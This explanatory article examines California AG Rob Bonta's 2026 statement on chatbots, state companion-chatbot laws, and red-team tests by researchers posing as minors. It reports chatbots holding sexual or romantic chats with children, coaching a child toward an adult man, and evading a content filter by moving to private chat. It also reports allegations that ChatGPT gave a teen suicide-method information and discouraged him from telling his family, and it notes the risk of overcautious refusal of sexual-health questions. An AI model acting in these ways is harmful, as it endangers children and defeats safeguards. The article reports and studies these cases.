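# Rob Bonta's February 2026 statement on chatbots, sexual conversations with minors and suicide instructions

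## What Rob Bonta said in February 2026

On February 17, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that AI chatbots are unacceptable if they hold sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. As attorney general, Bonta can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, had by then been in force for less than seven weeks. Parents in California and Florida had already accused chatbot companies of contributing to the suicides of their teenage sons.

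Bonta made the remark in downtown San Francisco, in a joint interview with William Tong, the attorney general of Connecticut. The Reuters story, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu, Dastin and Cherney, 2026), was mostly about other things and gave the remark one sentence. Outlets that reprinted the story differ on whether that sentence is a direct quotation. Hong Kong's *The Standard* put it in quotation marks: "AI chatbots that have sexually explicit conversations with youth", Bonta said, "or tell them how to commit suicide are unacceptable". Malaysia's *The Star* printed the same words in the same order, but as reported speech. The Philippine broadcaster DZRH and the newspaper *BusinessWorld* also left out the quotation marks.

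Quotation marks indicate the speaker's exact words, while reported speech may be a paraphrase. The wording is identical in all four copies, so any paraphrase was probably light, and perhaps an editor just added or dropped the marks. Still, it would be unwise to rely much on Bonta having said "youth" rather than "minors" or "children". The story is also an account of an interview, not a transcript, so he may have said more on the subject than Reuters printed.

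### What the sentence covers

Bonta named two kinds of conduct: having a sexually explicit conversation and telling someone how to commit suicide. The first means an exchange of messages and not, for instance, a picture that a chatbot generates. Read literally, the second is narrower than the public worry about chatbots and suicide, which also includes chatbots that encourage a suicidal user, or talk a user out of seeking help, without giving instructions.

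Both halves of Bonta's statement are about young people, since "them" refers back to "youth". He was not talking about adults, although a suicidal adult can be harmed in the same way. He gave no age limit and did not say whether it matters that the company knew, or could have known, that it was dealing with a child.

In the story as printed, Bonta named no company, cited no statute and announced no investigation or lawsuit over either kind of conduct. "Unacceptable" is not a legal term. A California court applying the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute on business practices, would ask whether a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta also called the chatbots themselves unacceptable, but a chatbot cannot be sued, and any legal duty falls on the person or company that offers it.

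Bonta had also used the word "unacceptable" in September 2025, when he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. "The recent deaths are unacceptable", they wrote, in a passage that Townhall quoted. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, and that this "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". The letter went further than the February statement, because it addressed a specific company, gave a legal ground and threatened enforcement. About a week earlier, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general had written to twelve AI companies after reports of sexually inappropriate exchanges between chatbots and children. He had therefore already addressed both parts of what he told Reuters in February, which reads best as a short restatement of his existing position.

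### The rest of the interview

The main news in the Reuters story was that Bonta's office was building its own AI expertise, which he said it was "beefing up" through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Hu and colleagues added that the state legislature was considering a bill to require such a program, but Bonta was going ahead without waiting for a statute. The description fits SB 69, which, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*, would have the attorney general set up a dedicated team, hire or train legal and technical staff, and consult outside experts. If that is the bill Reuters meant, "considering" overstated its progress, because a committee had held it back in August 2025.

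The enforcement matter Bonta discussed at most length was a different one, involving Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In January his office had ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material and of sexual images of real people without their consent (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Bonta told Reuters that he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had ended, and that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did". xAI did not respond to Reuters, though it had said in January that it had added measures to reject requests for sexualized images of real people. The case shows that Bonta was willing to act against an AI company over sexual material, but it concerns images, many of them of adults, rather than sexual conversations with minors or suicide instructions.

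He was milder about OpenAI. His office had helped oversee the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, and he said state authorities had told it that California has an "ongoing interest" in its efforts to keep its products safe. He also warned against giving Congress sole authority to regulate AI, citing its gridlock on data protection and AI. A week earlier, he had joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in urging Congress not to override state laws that protect children online.

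Connecticut Attorney General William Tong called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time". He expected it to become a bigger fight than the one over opioids, the addictive painkillers over which the states won multibillion-dollar settlements. Tong helped lead the states' joint opioid cases, and in December 2025 his fellow attorneys general elected him president of the National Association of Attorneys General for the coming year, according to the association's *Connecticut Attorney General William Tong Elected as President of National Association*.

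He had also made much the same comparison before. Swift (2025), in *As Tong takes leadership of attorneys general, states confront tech on AI*, reported him calling the coming trials over social media addiction "the defining fight of our time" and likening them to the tobacco and opioid cases because all three involve addiction. That reasoning applies only partly to his February 2026 statement. A child may well come to depend on a chatbot, but Bonta was objecting to what a chatbot says to a child, and a single conversation could be enough to do harm. The opioid comparison is more useful as a hint that many states might act together against the industry, with consumer protection law as one of their tools.

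Both men also spoke to Bloomberg that Tuesday about their antitrust case against the concert company Live Nation, as Bloomberg Law's *States Prepared to Pursue Live Nation Trial Even If DOJ Settles* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *US state attorneys general ready to take Live Nation to trial* together show. The chatbot remark seems to have been part of a round of press interviews on several subjects, which would help explain why it is so general.

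State Senator Steve Padilla also introduced SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots and children's safety, on February 17. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*, Padilla amended the bill on March 25, a committee first voted on it on April 20, and the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on May 19. It became law on September 10 and is now known as Adam's Law. Reuters did not mention the bill, and nothing in its legislative history connects it to the interview. The shared date is not evidence that Bonta and Padilla coordinated.

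### Who Bonta is and what his office does

Bonta is a Democrat and a graduate of Yale Law School. He worked as a deputy city attorney in San Francisco and sat in the State Assembly, the lower house of the legislature, from 2012 to 2021. Governor Gavin Newsom then appointed him attorney general to replace Xavier Becerra, who had left for President Biden's cabinet. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Swears in Rob Bonta as Attorney General of California* (2021) describes him as the state's 34th attorney general and the first Filipino American in the post. Voters elected him to the office in November 2022, and he still held it at the end of November 2026.

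Every American state has an attorney general, and voters in 43 states elect theirs directly. The National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do* lists several roles, including giving formal legal opinions to state agencies, acting as a public advocate in areas such as consumer protection and antitrust, and proposing legislation. An attorney general can therefore press lawmakers for a new rule, and Bonta often does, but only the legislature and the governor (or the voters, by ballot measure) can make one. The California constitution, as reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, makes the attorney general the state's "chief law officer", with a duty to see that its laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced". It also gives the office direct supervision over every district attorney and sheriff.

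Bonta runs the California Department of Justice, for which the governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Little more than half of the money was for legal work, and only a fraction of the legal staff deal with matters like chatbots. The most relevant sections are those that handle consumer protection and supervise charitable trusts. Bonta had a say in the restructuring of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, because his department supervises such trusts.

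AI companies have reasons to listen to Bonta. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and SB 243 also covers companies based elsewhere, because it defines an "operator" as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. A company that has to change its product for California may also find it simpler to change it everywhere. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, predicted that California's AI laws, together with enforcement by Bonta's office, would likely shape what other jurisdictions do. Law firms have an interest in telling clients that new rules matter, but the prediction is plausible, given that California was the first state to pass a law regulating the developers of the most advanced AI models.

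### General assistants and companion chatbots

Bonta spoke of "AI chatbots" without further description, and the term covers products that people use in quite different ways.

People use general assistants such as ChatGPT for many tasks, including explaining homework, drafting letters, writing computer code and settling arguments. On companion products such as Character.AI, users talk to a character with a name and a personality, often for weeks or months, and the character may play a friend or a romantic partner. Both kinds of product run on much the same technology, large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of a conversation. They differ mostly in design and marketing: the persona, how much the product remembers from one conversation to the next, and what the company tells customers it is for.

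Users do not keep to these categories. A teenager who opens a general assistant for help with an essay can end up telling it about a breakup, and may come back the next night to continue. The allegations made public by 2025 involved both kinds of product. According to Governing, the parents of a 16-year-old in California alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in them and encouraged him to go through with his suicide. A mother in Florida alleged in a lawsuit that a Character.AI bot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that contributed to his death.

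California's lawmakers have described companion chatbots in more than one way, and the descriptions cover different products. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes them as systems "marketed specifically to provide users with emotional support", to simulate friendship or romance, and to fulfill social needs. That description would exclude an assistant sold for schoolwork and office work. The statutory definition, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes, is based on what the system can do. It covers an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. A general assistant could well meet that definition, however its maker advertises it. The law excludes some products, including bots used only for customer service.

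Companies have a large stake in which chatbots the law covers. Child safety advocates and the technology industry were already disputing this in 2025, while Newsom was deciding which of that year's bills to sign. A year later, McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. Bonta's sentence doesn't distinguish between types of chatbot. Taken at face value, he was objecting to the conduct in any chatbot, including ones that the companion chatbot statutes may not cover.

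### The questions the sentence raises

Few people would defend a chatbot that did either of the things Bonta described, but his sentence is hard to apply because it leaves several questions open. A lawyer would need answers to them before deciding whether to bring a case, as would an engineer deciding what to block.

- What conduct counts? A 15-year-old might ask a chatbot a frank question about contraception, or might draw it into an erotic role-play, and both conversations could contain explicit words. A chatbot might likewise mention suicide in a history lesson, in a short story or in answer to a user in crisis.
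- Which products does the law reach? The same words can come from a companion app, a general assistant or a character in a video game, and the operator's duties may differ in each case.
- Toward whom? A company cannot treat children differently unless it has some way of telling who they are, and a 14-year-old can type in a false date of birth.
- With what consequence? The attorney general might send a letter, open an investigation or ask a court for penalties. He might also find that no law in force forbids what happened, in which case his remaining option is to ask the legislature for a new one.

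## What counts as a sexual conversation with a minor

Bonta did not define a sexually explicit conversation, and neither do California's companion chatbot laws. The phrase ordinarily means an exchange in which a chatbot describes sexual acts, or addresses the user as a sexual partner, in explicit terms. This often happens in role-play, when the user and the chatbot each play a character and take turns writing a scene that becomes sexual. It can also happen outside role-play, when a chatbot comments sexually on a child's body or urges the child to do something sexual.

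In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent AI companies a list of examples of chatbot behavior that parents had reported. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 1119* (2026), chatbots with adult personas had simulated sexual activity with children and told them to hide the relationship from their parents. One chatbot played a 21-year-old who tried to convince a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for a sexual encounter. The attorneys general called such exchanges more widespread than they had imagined, though parents' reports alone cannot show how common they are.

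### What it is not

The law treats sexual images of children separately from sexual conversations with them. It looks at the content of the image, so an image that a chatbot makes for an adult can be illegal even though no child took part in the conversation. Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people, harm the person depicted, who may never have used the product. Bonta acted in January 2026 over images of this kind that users made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

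Romantic role-play is closer to what Bonta described, but it need not be sexual. A character can tell a 14-year-old that it loves her, ask about her day and act hurt when she logs off without saying anything sexual. Bonta's sentence, taken literally, doesn't cover this. Child safety groups still object to it because a child may come to depend on the character and because the role-play can easily turn sexual.

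Sex education shares much of its vocabulary with erotica, so a filter that blocks forbidden words will block both. Any workable rule has to be based on the text's purpose, which is much harder to assess automatically.

### SB 243 and the word "visual"

SB 243's rule on sexual content protects users the operator knows are minors. With these users, the operator must take "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or from telling the minor outright to take part in such conduct, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026).

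The rule on material covers only "visual" material, such as pictures and video, so it doesn't apply to a written sex scene. Only the rule on direct statements applies to text, and a chatbot playing a lover can describe sex acts between two characters at length without telling the child to do anything. Role-play is full of instructions to the other player, though, and an order to the user's character could also count as an order to the child. Most text-only erotic role-play still seems to fall outside the law.

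Summaries often make SB 243 sound broader than this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes a duty to keep chatbots from "suggesting or engaging in sexually explicit content". The Assembly committee's staff wrote in their analysis of SB 1119 that SB 243 requires operators to prevent "sexually explicit material". Bonta's February 2026 statement was about text conversations, and California mostly had no rule against the conduct he called unacceptable in them, though a reader of either summary would conclude that it did.

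### SB 300, the attempt to widen the rule

Padilla, who had also written SB 243, tried to change this within days of the law taking effect. On January 5, 2026, he put new wording for the sexual-content clause into SB 300, replacing the text of a bill about public officials' conflicts of interest. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) shows that he struck out "visual" and extended the clause to "facilitating the exchange of" sexually explicit material, which would have covered written role-play. He also struck out "institute reasonable measures to", so that an operator would have had to prevent the output altogether.

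The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0 on January 26. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it, and their objection to the second edit was serious. A language model's output is probabilistic, so no operator can guarantee that a given sentence will never appear. SB 243 also lets injured users sue. The trade groups argued that a flat duty to prevent bad replies would create a "de facto strict liability regime", in which a single one could make a careful company as liable as a careless one. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that operators would be liable whatever measures they took, but answered that if the risk of liability was really so great, this raised "significant questions about the safety of these products for minors".

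Descriptions of the bill also conflicted with its text on what the operator had to know. The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, praised the bill for a "constructive knowledge" standard, under which a company is responsible if it should have realized a user was a minor. The bill's official digest described the same standard. But the operative text required "actual knowledge", which is arguably no broader than SB 243's "knows" and gives a company little reason to look for signs of a user's age.

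SB 300 passed two Assembly committees, 12 to 1 and 13 to 0. On August 30, the Assembly moved it to the inactive file at the request of Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, and it died there when the session ended, so the January 5 wording was its final version. The legislative record doesn't include a reason for the move, but the likely reason is SB 1119, which both houses approved the next day and which deletes the clause that SB 300 would have amended.

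### What Adam's Law covers

SB 1119, now Adam's Law, takes a different approach. An operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of outputs, so the flat duty in SB 300 did not survive. Three items on the list concern sex or romance, in the enacted text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces:

- "Engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with a child user".
- Depicting the child or anyone else engaging in such matter or material, "including a sexual deepfake".
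- "Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child".

The drafting is untidy. "Matter" in this part of California law means a thing, such as a book or a recording, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could engage in one. The defined term is "child sexual abuse material", but the list uses only "sexual abuse material". A court would probably treat the two phrases as equivalent and read "engaging in" as producing or exchanging.

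The clause on romantic interest was a late addition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the June version of the bill does not mention it. By then the teachers' union CFT wanted to ban programming chatbots to simulate "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship with children", and other groups wanted California to follow a bill New York had just passed. The committee's staff suggested that Padilla consider the New York bill, and by the end of August the ban on romantic interest was in the text. Friendship, which CFT had also wanted to ban, is not on the list, although a chatbot may not claim to understand the child through "a special or unique relationship".

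The list in Adam's Law leaves out SB 243's ban on directly telling a child to engage in sexual conduct. Suppose a chatbot directly encourages a 13-year-old, in plain and inoffensive language, to sleep with her boyfriend. The reply is neither obscene nor an expression of the chatbot's own romantic interest, so a prosecutor using Adam's Law would have to rely on the operator's general duty to reduce foreseeable risks to children.

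The timing may also leave six months in which neither law has a working rule on sexual content. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) points out that most California bills take effect on January 1 of the following year, and the section that deletes SB 243's clause has no later date of its own. The new list applies only from July 1, 2027.

### The test for obscene matter

Adam's Law takes its definition of obscene matter from section 311 of the California Penal Code, which closely follows the test that the US Supreme Court laid down in *Miller v. California* (1973). Material is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions, each time taken as a whole:

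1. To the average person, applying contemporary statewide standards, it appeals to the prurient interest, which roughly means a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. It depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
3. It lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973), a case about a book without pictures, that words alone can be obscene. But the bar is high. Shops openly sell explicit erotic novels, so it is hard to argue that an ordinary sex scene is patently offensive by the standards of the state's adults. Section 311 uses that adult standard, not a test of whether the material is suitable for a 15-year-old.

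The phrase "taken as a whole" is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a novel, where the whole is the book. With a chatbot, the whole could be one reply, an evening's session or three months of messages, most of them about school and video games. The sexual part will look smaller when a court considers a longer stretch.

The legislature could have used the definition of "harmful matter" in Section 313 of the Penal Code, which sets a similar test but asks whether the material has serious value for minors. That definition would have covered more of what worries parents. Legislators may have preferred the stricter term, obscenity, because the First Amendment does not protect it, so a ban is easier to defend in court. When the bill passed, though, *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, announced that it covered "sexually explicit material". That is a good deal broader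 than the statute, since a text can be sexually explicit without being obscene.

### Five conversations

The table applies the three texts to five conversations, on the assumption that the operator knows the user's age in all but the fourth. The results are predictions based on the texts' wording, not court rulings.

| Conversation | SB 243 | SB 300 (never enacted) | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
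| Explicit text role-play with a 15-year-old | Mostly outside | Inside | Inside if obscene, or if the character shows romantic interest in the child |
| A romantic character that never turns sexual | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| A factual answer about contraception | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Explicit role-play with a teenager who claims to be 20 | Outside, unless the operator knows better | Outside, unless the operator knows better | Depends mainly on the age signal from the user's device |
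| A sexual scene in a story that a 17-year-old is writing | Outside | Probably inside | Probably outside |

The role-play with a 15-year-old is the plainest example of what Bonta objected to, and even Adam's Law covers it only indirectly. Deciding whether the text is obscene could require expert witnesses and a jury. The romance clause is easier to apply, because in most erotic role-play the chatbot's character desires the child's character. An operator might argue that lust is not romance, or that the interest was in a fictional character and not in the child. These arguments would probably not appeal to a jury, but the statute doesn't rule them out.

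That second argument is stronger when the conversation isn't sexual. If a drama student asks a chatbot to read Romeo's lines so she can practice Juliet's, it will produce declarations of love, but nobody would say it was courting her. A companion character that calls the same girl by her own name every night is simulating interest in her. The clause should cover the companion but not the rehearsal, but an operator has to make that distinction automatically across millions of conversations.

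Facts about contraception are safe under Adam's Law because they have scientific value and no prurient appeal. The law's exception for age-appropriate information covers "abuse, neglect, bullying, or other unsafe circumstances" and doesn't mention sexual health. Operators might worry about a different item on the list, which bars a chatbot from attempting to "diagnose or treat" a child's physical health. Explaining how the pill works is surely fine, but recommending a particular pill to a girl who has described her migraines starts to look like treatment. A cautious company might refuse to discuss contraception at all, which would hurt teenagers who have nobody else to ask.

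A minor can get around SB 243 fairly easily by giving a false age, because the operator's duty depends on whether it knows the user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that what counts as knowing may depend on what information the operator collects. If a user says she is 20 and later complains about her tenth-grade homework, a company that never analyzes its chats for age could say it didn't know she was a minor. Adam's Law relies mainly on an age signal from the phone or computer, so the user's own claim matters less, although a child on a parent's phone could still pass for an adult. False ages matter more now because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would produce "erotica for verified adults".

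SB 300 would have gone furthest in the case of the story by a 17-year-old. Its wording had no exception for literature, so an operator that helped with a love scene in a coming-of-age novel could have been liable for producing sexually explicit material. The obscenity test protects such a scene because it requires judging the work as a whole and considering its literary value. But role-play is also a story, with the user as a character, and a teenager who wants erotic role-play can ask for help with a novel. An operator that cannot reliably tell the two apart will probably refuse both, even though the law does not require it to.

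### What Meta's guidelines allowed

The best-known evidence on sexual talk with children is an internal Meta rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reported on in August 2025. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could say. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive. It marked as acceptable a reply that praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Global News reprinted the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025).

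The rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. Reuters quoted no matching limit for teenagers. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, though the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" replies.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said the company's policies already prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the revised document.

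Stone's account is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the text, because a contractor's isolated mistake would not normally have got past the lawyers and the chief ethicist. But a rulebook only sets the limits of what is allowed, and it can't show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children. Most of the text Reuters quoted was romantic or suggestive rather than explicit, so the romance clause in Adam's Law would have covered it, but SB 243's clause on sexual content would not.

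Meta has since changed its products. In October 2025, it announced parental controls for its AI characters, along with restrictions on sensitive topics and on which characters teenagers can use.

### Tests by researchers posing as minors

The most recent test was of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI said the product had stronger protections around romantic and sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) describes how the testers posed as children, including a 13-year-old whose account they had linked to a parent's. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens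 Risk Assessment* (2026) lists the refusal of explicit sexual role-play among the protections that held up.

That result deserves some weight because Common Sense Media had reason to look for failures. It sponsored AB 1064, supported Adam's Law, and in the same assessment rated OpenAI's product an "Unacceptable Risk" on other grounds, such as parental alerts that never arrived. But the finding is about explicit role-play, and a romance that stops short of it is a separate problem.

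A broader 2026 test suggests that this separate problem is harder. In korabench's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, one AI system played a child, aged either 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, and chatted with 11 popular apps. A second AI system graded the 1,144 conversations against 26 risks, most of them not sexual, and failed 47%. Most apps responded adequately when the child raised something explicit, such as sexual abuse. They did worse on grooming, in which an abuser gradually wins a child's trust, and on emotional attachment. Seven of the 11 coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties.

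This last failure doesn't fit the legal categories well, because the sexual danger comes from the man. The chatbot acts as a helpful friend and need not produce anything obscene or romantic, so none of the three clauses on sex and romance in Adam's Law clearly covers it.

The testers acknowledged that an AI system may not write as children do and that short conversations miss whatever builds up over weeks. They ran every test in English and in the United States, and they called each score a snapshot because the apps change quickly. In one test, Character.AI promised a lonely 10-year-old that it would never leave her and would keep her secret, although the company had announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18. The testers opened each app in its default mode and set up a child's profile only where sign-up required one, so the exchange may show how easily a child can get in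 as an adult rather than what the company offers users it knows are children.

Companies also test one another's chatbots this way. Contractors for Meta reportedly used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

The 2025 tests found much cruder failures, but they covered different products, so comparing the two years cannot show how much any one chatbot has improved. In September 2025 ParentsTogether Action (2025), a family advocacy group, published a test of Character.AI that used accounts registered to children. With help from Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, its researchers sorted harmful exchanges into five categories. They counted a harmful exchange about every five minutes. Futurism reported 296 instances of "grooming and sexual exploitation" and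 173 of emotional manipulation and addiction. The sexual category is broad, so 296 is not a count of explicit conversations.

Character.AI has changed more than any other product in these tests. It announced the ban on minors a month after that report, and it is now in bankruptcy, according to the blogger Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The app is for sale together with the records of what users wrote to its characters, and one bidder has offered $10 million. Brinsa also describes an exchange, now part of a public bankruptcy filing, in which a character who claimed to be 21 talked sexually with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. When the app's filter blocked one of the messages, the character suggested moving to a private chat, and the role-play continued.

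A few months earlier, reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* posed as users aged 13 to 17 in hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of which spoke in the licensed voices of celebrities such as John Cena. The chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conversations with users who had identified themselves as minors, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. The reporters deliberately steered the conversations toward sex to test the safeguards, so the result shows what a determined teenager could have obtained but is little evidence of what an ordinary one would have encountered. The tests predate Meta's revised guidelines and the new parental controls.

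In April 2025 Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford tested Character.AI and two apps marketed as companions, Replika and Nomi. Futurism reported that the testers easily got past the age checks and drew the chatbots into sexually abusive role-play involving minors. In July 2026 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed safety changes at six companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI but not the makers of Replika and Nomi. Those two makers may have made changes that the staff didn't record, but the 2025 results are the ones to go by for their apps until someone tests them again.

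## What counts as telling a minor how to commit suicide

The second half of Bonta's sentence, taken literally, covers only instructions for suicide. California law treats instructions differently from other replies on the subject, so it helps to separate five things a chatbot may do:

- Giving instructions means explaining how a person could end their life, or helping a user improve a plan.
- Encouragement means urging the user to go through with it, or presenting death as a good choice. It need not include any practical information.
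- Validating despair means agreeing that nothing will get better, or that nobody else understands. It can follow from a chatbot's general tendency to agree with whoever is typing.
- Failing to refer the user to help is an omission. The chatbot carries on with the homework and never mentions a crisis line or a trusted adult.
- Prevention information is legitimate. It includes warning signs, advice on talking to a suicidal friend, and an account of what happens when someone calls a crisis line.

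Instructions and prevention information can be hard to tell apart. A student writing a health report, a parent deciding what to lock away, or a child at risk of suicide might all ask which methods are most common. The right reply depends on who is asking and why, and a chatbot often has little evidence of either beyond the conversation.

### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 has one rule on suicide content, and it protects both adults and children. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". (Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide.) At a minimum, the protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. Operators must also report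 each year on these crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

The rule applies regardless of age, so it still protects a child who claims to be 20. That makes it broader than both Bonta's wording and SB 243's clause on sexual content.

Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who sued Character.AI's maker over her son's death, read the law even more broadly. When Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, she said that a companion chatbot would no longer "be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide", as CP24's *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* (2025) reported. But the text forbids running a chatbot without a protocol, and doesn't forbid any particular reply. A company with a sensible, published protocol could argue that it had complied even if its chatbot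 gave a teenager instructions. A family's lawyer would answer that a protocol that lets instructions through is hardly one "for preventing" them. The statute doesn't specify how well the protocol has to work.

A complete ban on the subject would also do harm, because a chatbot that couldn't mention suicide couldn't direct a suicidal child to a hotline, which the same clause requires. So "suicide content" in the statute cannot mean every mention of suicide, but operators have to work out what it does mean.

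### What Adam's Law adds

Adam's Law leaves SB 243's protocol rule in force, so the six-month gap that may open in the rules on sexual content in 2027 doesn't extend to suicide. Under the enacted text that CalMatters reproduces, operators that admit children will have two further duties from July 1, 2027. They must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from "encouraging" a child to engage in self-harm or suicidal ideation. That clause doesn't list suicide itself, but a court would surely treat it as a form of self-harm. Operators must also have a documented crisis response protocol to reduce any material risk of the chatbot telling a child something that "promotes" suicide, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a timely and clear referral to a crisis service.

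No clause explicitly mentions validating despair. The chatbot may not discourage a child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or a suitable adult, and it may not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. A reply that only agreed with a 14-year-old that life was hopeless would break neither rule, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it promoted suicidal ideation. That seems a fair reading, but an operator could contest it.

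Chatbots can probably give minors suicide prevention information. The law's exception for age-appropriate resources doesn't mention suicide, but it covers "unsafe circumstances", and a child thinking about suicide is plainly in them. If a chatbot went further and tried to talk the child through a crisis, its operator might still worry about the ban on attempting to treat a child's mental health.

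The law goes further when the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. It must then do at least one of two things:

- Notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless the notice itself would risk serious harm to the child. The operator must tell the child that it is doing so.
- Give the child a quick, direct connection to 988, the national crisis line, or to an equivalent service.

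In such a case, the enacted text lets the operator choose the crisis line instead of notifying a parent, even when a parent's account is linked. Senator Padilla's office and some news reports described the law as requiring notice to a parent. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, only if it knows from the conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. It must then also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

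When a parent has already linked accounts and nothing suggests danger at home, it's hard to see why the operator should be free not to tell them. There are reasons to give the operator that choice, since some children are in danger from a parent, and teenagers often hold back from health professionals because they fear their parents will find out. But a crisis line helps only a child who agrees to use it, while a parent can go to the child in person.

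### Whether neutral instructions count

Neither statute mentions instructions for suicide. If a child asks for them and the chatbot answers in a neutral, factual tone, without urging anything, it is unclear whether the chatbot has encouraged or promoted suicide.

An operator's best argument comes from the wording of Adam's Law. Another item on the same list bars a chatbot from "encouraging or instructing" a child to get around parental controls. Legislators used both words there but only one in the clause on self-harm, and courts usually presume that such a difference is deliberate. Section 401 of California's Penal Code, which covers assisted suicide, also lists aiding, advising and encouraging as separate acts.

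A prosecutor would argue that if a child has said she wants to die, a reply that calmly supplies the details treats her plan as reasonable, and she may well take that as approval. "Promotes" is easier to prove than "encouraging", because promoting something can mean helping to bring it about. Both arguments are weaker if the child has shown no distress and simply asks the question.

The prosecutor could also use other clauses. Instructions are "suicide content" under SB 243, whatever their tone, although that law only requires a protocol. Adam's Law requires operators to assess foreseeable physical harm to children before releasing a chatbot, and to take measures that reasonably reduce it. General duties like these cover the conduct Bonta called unacceptable more clearly than any specific ban does. Adding "or instructing" to the clause on self-harm would have removed the doubt about whether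 it covers instructions.

### The Adam Raine case

Adam's Law is evidently named after Adam Raine, a high school student from Orange County who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. On August 26, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a maker can be responsible for a defective product even if it took care.

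The parents allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They allege that it urged him to think positively at first, but gave him information about methods from January 2025 and continued to do so after he described his suicide attempts. They also allege that it discouraged him from telling his mother, suggested that it understood him better than his family did, and helped him draft a suicide note. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* cites the complaint's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

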